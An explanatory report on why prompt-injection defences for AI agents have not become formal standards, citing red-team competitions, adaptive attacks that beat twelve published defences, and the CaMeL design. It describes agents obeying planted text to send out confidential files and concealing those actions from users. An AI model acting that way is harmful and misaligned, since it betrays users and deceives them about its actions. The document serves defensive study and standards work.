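# Why research on securing AI agents has been slow to enter formal standards

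## How a security technique becomes a standard

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. The model only produces text. Software around it, called scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions such as opening a web page, running a program or sending a message. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that lets it take "a range of discretionary actions".

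Manipulating an AI agent can do more harm than manipulating a chatbot, because an agent can delete files or move money as well as produce bad text. Researchers have proposed many mitigations (techniques that make an attack or failure less likely or less harmful), but few are required by any formal standard. This is partly because of the techniques themselves and partly because of what a standard has to contain.

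### An assistant that reads email

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant that can read their email and send files to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains white text on a white background with an instruction to send the newest contract to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the user loses a confidential file without clicking on anything.

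The weakness lies in how the assistant assembles its input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one run of text, and the model simply predicts the next token (a word or part of one). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explained that nothing inside the model separates instructions to follow from data to process.

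The article's title refers to an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can fully prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. Language models have no such built-in separation between instructions and other text. Developers can train a model to rank their instructions above anything in an email, label outside text as data, or filter out suspicious messages, but none of these creates that separation within the model. David C therefore concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Filters that block known phrases are the least effective, because an attacker can reword a request without limit.

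David C advised putting the main protection outside the model, in ordinary software that restricts what the assistant can do whatever text the model produces. The article repeats a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email would then be unable to send files, because the stranger has no permission to send them.

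### From a good idea to a requirement

Whether anyone has to follow a security rule depends on the kind of document that contains it. A research result, typically a paper with experiments, is not binding. Guidance is official or professional advice that is also voluntary, and nobody issues certificates for following it. David C's article is guidance, although it aligns its advice with a document from ETSI, a European standards body.

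An industry specification is a technical document that companies or an open-source project maintain. Developers have a practical reason to follow it, since a product that departs from it may no longer connect to other products. A formal standard comes from a recognised standards body or a government standards agency after a set procedure, which usually includes published drafts, a comment period and formal approval. Most formal standards are voluntary, but they become binding when a law, a regulator, a purchasing rule or a contract refers to them.

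Security standards consist largely of controls. A control is a single requirement worded so that an assessor can check it. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for information systems. Conformity assessment is the testing, audit or declaration that shows a product or organisation meets a standard. The gap in agent security is between published mitigations and controls that an assessor can check.

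Turning a security rule into a precise requirement can be difficult. Suppose a drafter writes the rule about privileges as "The system shall disable file transfer once the model has processed content from an external sender." An assessor can send a test email and check whether the file function still responds. But the assistant may store a summary of the email and read it again the next morning, and the requirement doesn't specify whether the restriction still applies then. The requirement would also block some transfers the user wants. For example, the user's accountant, who is also an external sender, might email to ask for a tax form. The drafter can add an exception for files the user approves, but then has to define approval and needs some evidence that people read what they approve.

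### What a technique needs

A technique must meet several conditions before a standards body can turn it into a control. It must apply to a stable part of a system, one that will still exist in recognisable form when the standard takes effect. The requirement must be precise enough that two assessors reading it look for the same thing. There must also be a repeatable test, or a product will pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

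There must also be evidence that the technique works without requiring too much money, skill or patience from the people who run it. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with SELinux and AppArmor, two systems that can confine a program to exactly the resources it needs. The policies that ship with most Linux distributions are too permissive or too complicated to adapt, and operators often switch them off or work around them. For agents, the most important evidence here is data on how a mitigation performs in real use, including its failures, the money and effort it requires, and its effect on the agent's usefulness.

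Finally, the people who vote on the standard must agree to it. In many standards bodies, they are delegates from companies and governments, and some of those companies sell products that a new requirement would make more expensive or keep off the market.

How hard the conditions are to meet depends on whether the standard prescribes a technique or an outcome. "Use parameterised queries for every database call" prescribes a technique, and an assessor can check it by reading the code. "No visitor to the website shall be able to run database commands" prescribes an outcome, so engineers can choose how to achieve it, but the assessor has to attack the site to check it. Requiring a technique makes verification easier but ties everyone to the method that looked best when the standard was approved. A required outcome can stay in the standard when methods change, provided there is a test that shows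 whether a system achieves it.

A standard can require a technique or an outcome, and both are difficult for an email assistant. Requiring a technique means choosing now among defences that may not suit next year's assistants. The obvious outcome to require is that the assistant never obeys a stranger's email, but this is hard to verify because there are endless ways to phrase an instruction. Researchers usually measure the share of attacks that succeed, which covers only the attacks somebody tried. Standards bodies often require a process instead, such as testing before each release. An assessor can confirm that the tests took place, but this is little evidence that the assistant is safe.

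### A passage that worked: post-quantum cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key or check each other's digital signatures. Many common methods rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST held a competition to find replacements before anyone built one. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards* (2024) gives the competition's history and the number of algorithms left at each stage.

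| Date | Stage | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST issues a public call for candidates | |
| November 2017 | Submissions close | 82 |
| December 2017 | First round begins | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round begins | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round begins | 15 |
| July 2022 | NIST selects algorithms to standardise | 4 |
| August 2023 | NIST publishes draft standards for comment | 3 |
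| August 2024 | The first standards take effect | 3 |

NIST defined security for its post-quantum cryptography standards before anyone submitted a scheme. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes the definitions. For general use, an encryption scheme had to prevent an attacker from learning anything about the content of a message, even if the attacker could have other messages of their choosing decrypted. A signature scheme had to prevent an attacker from forging a signature on a new document, even if the attacker could obtain signatures on other documents of their choosing. Both definitions assume that the attacker can choose each query based on earlier answers. NIST also set five strength categories for how much computation a successful attack should take. Cryptographers measure this computation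 in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work.

NIST published the submissions so that anyone could try to break them. Rainbow, a signature scheme, became one of seven finalists in July 2020. Three months later Beullens (2020), in *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported two new attacks to NIST's public forum. The stronger one cut the security of Rainbow's three versions by 20, 40 and 55 bits. A loss of 20 bits means roughly a millionfold less work for the attacker. Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, then showed how to recover a secret key by guessing part of the solution and solving the equations that remain. For the weakest version in the second-round submission, each guess took about three and a half hours to try and roughly one in fifteen was right, so the whole attack needed about 53 hours on average. Beullens estimated that the corresponding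 third-round version would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half at the same speed. NIST dropped Rainbow. It also dropped GeMSS, another signature scheme, after an attack that recovered its keys, because the available repairs would have made it unacceptably slow.

In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, to a fourth round of study. Within weeks, researchers had worked out how to compute its secret from public information. A single-core PC was enough, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*, a news report in which Dustin Moody, the mathematician who leads the NIST project, took the episode as proof that the process was working. The timing supports him, since no standard yet contained SIKE. But SIKE had by then survived more than four years of public scrutiny, so a long period without a successful attack is weaker evidence of security than it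 looks.

NIST also rejected candidates that nobody had broken. Picnic, a signature scheme, depended on a fairly new cipher whose strength NIST could not confidently quantify, and the agency preferred a slower scheme built on older, better-studied components. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice between BIKE and HQC, two methods for agreeing on keys. Both occasionally fail to decrypt a message, and the failures must be extremely rare or an attacker can exploit them. Estimates of HQC's failure rate had been stable for years, while errors in the estimates for BIKE had exposed it to attack as late as the fourth round. Recent work suggested that small changes would fix BIKE, but NIST chose HQC because the analysis of HQC was more mature.

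The last stage of the process dealt with wording and testing. NIST received 43 sets of comments on the draft of its main key-agreement standard, 34 of them from individual academics and technologists. Several people pointed out that the core functions were hard to test because they draw random numbers and so give a different output each time. NIST split each of those functions in two, so that a tester can supply the random numbers and compare the output with a known answer. Two other commenters proposed a change that might have made some implementations more efficient. NIST declined, saying the community had not evaluated the changed version enough.

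### Where agent security falls short

The cryptography competition took seven years and eight months from call to standard. Agent security has had less time, since the term prompt injection dates only from 2022. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported that the initiative began in February 2026. At the competition's pace, its first standards would arrive in the autumn of 2033. Progress against SQL injection was also slow. By David C's account, attackers used it most around 2010, well over a decade after its discovery, and websites became safer only after years of breaches. Judged by timing alone, the lack of agent controls in 2026 is not unusual.

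The main difference is how well NIST could specify what it needed, rather than time. In 2016 it could tell cryptographers what a secure algorithm was and ask them to supply one. In 2026 NIST was asking the public how mature the available controls for agents were, how much their effectiveness changes with the model, scaffolding and tools, and how anyone could assess the security of a particular agent. These questions are about whether the conditions for a standard exist, and answering them will take the right kind of work as well as more time.

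AI agents most obviously lack the stability that helps a technique become a standard. A published algorithm stays as it is, and NIST wanted algorithms that would fit existing networks without major changes. An email assistant may get a new model in the spring and a connection to the user's calendar in the summer, and either could undo a defence that worked before. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software industry group BSA argued in its reply to NIST that "static policy enforcement" is difficult because agents switch between tools, and that their non-deterministic behaviour makes rule-based controls hard to apply.

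Like agents, the cryptographic functions were non-deterministic, and NIST dealt with that by letting testers supply the randomness. An assessor could do something similar with an agent, at least in a laboratory, by fixing the model version, the random choices and the contents of the mailbox. This would reproduce the agent's response to one email, but the assessor would learn very little about how the agent would respond to the same request in different words. A cryptographer can often tie the security of a whole scheme to one well-studied mathematical problem, but nobody has an equivalent for a model's response to arbitrary text.

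Hardly any tests exist for slower attacks. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and how long the attack takes. None of the benchmarks in the survey covered attacks that build up across several sessions, such as a planted note that an email assistant stores on Monday and acts on three weeks later. Seven of the 28 combinations of component and timescale had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of them. The counts are approximate, because one person did all the sorting and the search mostly left out vendors' advisories and talks at hacker conferences. Companies may well be running defences they have not written up, but a standards committee has little use for a defence that nobody has described.

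Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents and need adapting, but a committee would have to vote on how to adapt them. This step was easier in the post-quantum project because NIST made the selection itself and the Secretary of Commerce approved the result. NIST still had to consider the work of other standards bodies. It passed over Classic McEliece, an old and respected encryption scheme, partly because the International Organization for Standardization was already considering it and two incompatible standards might result.

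A permission check on the email assistant's file-sending function comes much closer to meeting the conditions than some other protections for agents. The check is ordinary software that gives the same answer to the same request. An assessor can inspect it, and NIST's catalogue already contains controls on access and least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its job requires). Defences that depend on the model's judgement have none of these advantages. An assistant could therefore pass a thorough audit of its permissions and still send the contract to a stranger, because its user allows it to send files.

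## Defences that train or filter the model against prompt injection

Developers who want an email assistant to be able to send files but ignore a stranger's instructions have to train the model or filter its inputs and outputs. They do both, and newer models resist more attacks than earlier ones. Standards bodies have still found little in this work to turn into a control, mainly because no test gives results that stay valid when attackers try something new.

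### How the defences work

One approach is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, while text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a web page, has no authority. The developer builds training examples in which a document contains a planted instruction and the correct response is to continue the user's task. Training on these examples makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions, but doesn't rule it out.

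A simpler method changes the layout of the input and leaves the model unchanged. The assistant's software can put markers around a stranger's email and add a line telling the model to treat everything between them as information only. It can also repeat the user's request after the email. David C cites work at Microsoft in which such markers made injection harder. But the markers are also text, and they work only to the extent that the model has learned to treat them as boundaries.

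Developers can also add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens text. It can estimate how likely each incoming email is to contain an attack before the assistant reads it, or check the assistant's output. The software blocks anything above a chosen score, and a stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary email. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that a small classifier can miss a disguised instruction that the larger main model will decode and follow, whereas a classifier as powerful as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

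Some detectors test whether a model follows instructions in outside text. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in that text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

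### Tests with old attacks and new ones

AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich, is a common test of these defences. It simulates an agent working in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and while working on it the agent comes across text directing it to do a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

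AgentDojo comes with a set of attacks, and a model that resists them may do much worse against others. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) demonstrated this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. CAISI tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and measuring them on others that they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the travel, Slack and banking settings, although nobody had designed them for those settings.

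CAISI also added harmful tasks that AgentDojo lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried them out. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks, but far more often on some tasks than on others. CAISI argued for looking at each task separately, because stealing a user's files is so much more damaging than sending an innocuous email that even a low success rate deserves attention.

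### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated programs that used the result of each attempt to revise the next. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. As is usual in security research, they assumed an attacker who knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power.

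Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and the automated attacks got past all of them most of the time.

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text off from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
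| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model still repeats a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Adaptive attacks succeed against both defences at least 96% of the time.

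Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks that had not been adapted to their defences. Nasr and colleagues also measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used AgentDojo's own attacks, so the earlier figures were accurate for attacks of that kind.

The rates in the table are not comparable across defences, because the team followed each original paper's setup and the setups differ. Some of the attackers also had help that a stranger sending an email would lack. For example, the programs attacking the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. But the human participants had only limited information and still beat every defence they faced. When the team compared people with the automated search on a subset of scenarios, the people collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded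 69% of the time.

A defence that fails this test may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But the team found no easy way to strengthen them. Many successful attacks looked harmless out of context, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot more legitimate text. Combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks either.

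Research on image recognition had gone through the same cycle. For about a decade, researchers published defences against images altered to fool a classifier, and others broke them with variants of known attacks. Training on a fixed collection of altered images helped little. Training gave meaningful protection only when it included a search for new attacks at every step, and then only against the kinds of attack in the search. Nasr and colleagues also concluded that a test can show that a defence is broken but never that it is robust, because passing the test shows only that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

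### A competition against thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger effort, a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. CAISI contributed to the analysis. Participants attacked thirteen models in scenarios that covered using software tools, programming and operating a computer through its screen.

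In each scenario, an agent was partway through a harmless task, and the participant could insert text at one point in the material it was processing. The participant could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and then concealed it in its reply to the user. In one example, an agent checking for urgent email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. Ordinary software checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model scored the reply.

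The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

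A skilled attacker with the same information as the participants could succeed more often than these rates suggest. The rates average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners, and a small number of skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single planted text, since real attackers rarely see the agent's conversation, but this is too reassuring given the differences in skill.

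The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The result of a standard test therefore depends largely on which attacks it uses. A laboratory that collected its attacks from weak models would give a strong model an almost perfect score and learn little about its security.

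CAISI called security evaluations "a continuously moving target" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, its account of the competition. Gray Swan has treated them that way by continuing to run new rounds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five further rounds between the first quarter of 2026 and August.

### What a hundred attempts add up to

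A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a chance *p* = 1% of succeeding, an attacker who makes ten attempts will succeed at least once about 10% of the time. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker gets through about 63% of the time. With five hundred attempts, success is almost certain.

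Repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each were independent, as figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply about 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The actual rates are lower because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Some attacks succeed within a few attempts and others fail however often the attacker tries, so the later attempts are increasingly made on the hard scenarios.

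CAISI's tests followed the same pattern. The average success rate across its five tasks rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts at each. If every task had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. An average of 80% would result if, for example, four of the tasks always succeeded within 25 attempts and the fifth never did.

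Other departures from independence favour the attacker. People learn from their failures, whereas the formula assumes that the fiftieth attempt is no better than the first. Successful attacks can also be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. Suppose an attacker sends messages to 10,000 assistants that all run on the same model, with an average success rate of 1%. The expected number of victims is 100 whether or not the attempts are independent. But if every assistant gets the same message, most messages are likely to work on hardly any of them, and an occasional one on thousands.

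Repeated attempts can also help the defender, because they leave traces. David C recommends logging what an agent does and responding to failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. A company that cuts off a suspicious sender after five messages limits the number of attempts, *n*, which training the model does not do.

### The figures developers publish

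AI developers report prompt injection test results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's capabilities and safety. The 2026 results show progress, but they vary widely with the agent's working environment. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. When attackers had 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

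Opus 5 did much better in July. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 0.13% chance of success. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, described the model as the company's most robust yet on the external injection benchmark.

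OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones, in which the attacker's instruction arrives through a tool. The email assistant faces the indirect kind. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time in August, while indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time across three versions of GPT-5.6. The October figures for GPT-6 Sol in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) amount to failure rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. Training has nearly eliminated successful direct attacks in OpenAI's tests, but about one indirect attack in 35 still works.

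A customer can't use these figures to compare companies. VentureBeat's survey of safety documents from the spring found that Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent use and, for several of them, reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score from an internal test that used known attacks and covered only the model's connections to outside services. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo. Even a rate of zero may reflect the test more than the model. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark that has achieved one. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one working attack is enough to show that a test with a rate of zero was incomplete.

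### Setting a pass mark

Claude Opus 4.5 would pass or fail a draft requirement such as "The attack success rate shall not exceed 1%" depending on how the assessor ran the test, even though the requirement looks easy to check.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Public competition, computer-use scenarios only | 1.1% |
| Rerun of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
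| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, a hundred attempts | 63% |

The attack success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in the competition could try an attack repeatedly and ask for a judgement only when it seemed to have worked. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the thirteen models. Dividing by the 67,634 attacks submitted for judgement gives 12.8%.

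The drafter could settle these points by writing the attacks, the number of attempts and the counting rule into the standard. Two laboratories would then get similar results for the same model, which a control needs. But once the attacks are public, developers can train their models to resist those specific attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A testing body could keep its attacks secret and replace them regularly, as Gray Swan does with its scenarios, but the test would then get harder or easier with each new set, and a 1% result from March would not be comparable to one from September.

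A certificate would also go out of date when the model or its settings changed. The same collection of attacks had a success rate of 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Against Kimi K2, the rate was 35% normally and 30% when the model reasoned at length before acting. An assistant's developer might change the model or its settings in an afternoon. The new model will often be safer, but confirming that requires repeating the test.

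NIST's cryptography competition defined strength as the amount of computation an attack requires. Prompt injection has no comparable unit, because an attacker's effort combines time, skill, computing power and knowledge of the target, and nobody has worked out how to convert one into another. Nasr and colleagues argue that, at a minimum, a defence must withstand a cluster of ordinary processors for 24 hours to provide real security in the cryptographic sense. None of the twelve defences they tested would meet that minimum.

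Comparisons between models are more dependable than absolute scores. The Claude models were the most robust in both the original competition and the reruns, although the order of the lower-ranked models changed. CAISI sees such comparisons as a way to inform customers about the risks of different models. A buyer can use a ranking to choose the best model available, but a ranking can't establish that a product is good enough to certify.

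### Whether an imperfect filter belongs in a standard

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers can ever fully remove language models' vulnerability to prompt injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. His article therefore warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and suggests not using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI has also said that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5.

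But standards do not usually require perfect protection. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 includes a control for protection against malicious software, although no scanner catches everything. The control requires organisations to run the protection where data enters and leaves a system, keep it up to date and deal with false alarms, but it sets no minimum detection rate. The payment card industry's security standard similarly requires a tool that detects and blocks attacks on public websites, typically a web application firewall. Red Hat compares injection filters to these firewalls and regards both as a safety net at best. A standard could similarly require an email assistant to screen incoming messages with an up-to-date classifier, and an assessor could check that the classifier was running without measuring its success rate.

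The comparison with malware scanning answers the objection that a standard has to wait for a complete solution, or even for a pass mark, but it is weaker on how much protection a filter gives. Someone who alters a malicious program to get past a scanner has to make sure it still runs, whereas someone who rewords an email only has to try it on the model. Malware scanners also have a long record of use, which helps organisations judge whether the protection is worth the false alarms. Injection defences were tested in simulated settings, so the results don't show how many real attacks a classifier would stop in a year or how many invoices it would hold back. A committee would need those figures to justify the expense to everyone who has to comply.

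A requirement to run a filter could also lead buyers to trust it too much. Commenters on NIST's work on agents have said that model-level defences are not enough on their own, and Dziemian and colleagues reached the same view from the competition. They call for designs that limit what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from determining which tools the agent uses. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, implements this idea in ordinary software outside the model.

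## CaMeL, a design with security guarantees and little deployment evidence

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its protection is separate from the model, so an assessor can inspect it and an attacker gains little by rewording an instruction. This separation allows CaMeL to offer guarantees that no trained model or filter provides. But the public evidence comes almost entirely from benchmarks, whose results differ on how much useful work the design allows. A standards committee would therefore know very little about how CaMeL performs when a company runs it for a year with real users.

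### How CaMeL handles the email assistant

CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison published in April 2023 and explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). Willison's design uses two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never sees what the quarantined model writes, and refers to it only by a label.

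CaMeL turns this arrangement into a program. From the user's request alone, the privileged model writes out the steps in a restricted form of the programming language Python. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, then carries out the steps and calls the tools. If the user wants a summary of the morning's messages, a simplified program would be:

```
messages = get_emails("today")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", messages)
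show_user(summary)
```

The program's second line passes the stranger's hidden instruction to the quarantined model. That model may well obey it, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `summary`. No line of the program sends a file, and the email can't add one because the privileged model finished the program before the interpreter opened the mailbox.

A request that does involve sending a file is harder to protect. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the newest contract to the client who requested it that morning:

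```
messages = get_emails("today")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the client's address", messages)
contract = newest_file("contracts")
send_file(contract, address)
```

The stranger can't add a step to this program either, but may still get the contract by sending an email that poses as the client. If the quarantined model returns the stranger's address from that email, the last line sends the contract there. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's original design.

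To address the flaw, CaMeL's interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Because `address` comes from `messages`, which outsiders wrote, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags. A policy for `send_file` might allow any address in the user's contacts and require the user's approval for others, so the agent could not send the contract to the unfamiliar address unless the user approved it.

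This is less restrictive than the rule in David C's article, which stops an assistant from sending files once it has opened a stranger's email. With CaMeL, the assistant could still send a tax form to the user's accountant, because the decision depends on the particular file and address.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The second is that the interpreter enforces the security policy on every tool call. Without policies, only the first part remains, and the attacker in the contract example succeeds.

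Untrusted text can still influence which part of the plan runs. If the program sends the contract when the client has accepted and a reminder otherwise, a forged acceptance will make it send the contract. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, because the plan included both actions from the start.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the text the user reads. A stranger's email could make the quarantined model leave a deadline out of a summary or insert a false phone number. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this kind of harm. CaMeL is meant to stop harmful actions like those in Gray Swan's competition, but not the misleading replies that concealed them.

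Information can also leak without passing through a tool call's arguments. Suppose a program loads an outside web page only if a private file mentions a merger. The page's owner learns from the visit that the file mentions one, although the interpreter never sent the file anywhere. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system, one of them by triggering an error.

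CaMeL's guarantees depend on correct trust labels. It treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL treats that text as the user's instructions. The privileged model can also misinterpret a genuine request and plan the wrong action. An assessor could therefore certify that CaMeL confines untrusted text to certain roles, but not that the assistant will do what its user wants.

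### When one agent instructs another

Many agents now delegate work to other agents, and CaMeL's guarantee can fail when they communicate. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

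The first two agents followed their original plans, but the coordinating agent inserted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker, so the data leaked even though each agent kept to its own plan.

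Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this weakness is general. They assumed that users can ask an agent to pass the result of any tool to any other tool or agent it can call. Under that assumption, if a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will put that data into another agent's instructions. The system therefore lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it.

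The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. This restores the guarantee, but every agent in the chain must use the same arrangement, including any that another company built.

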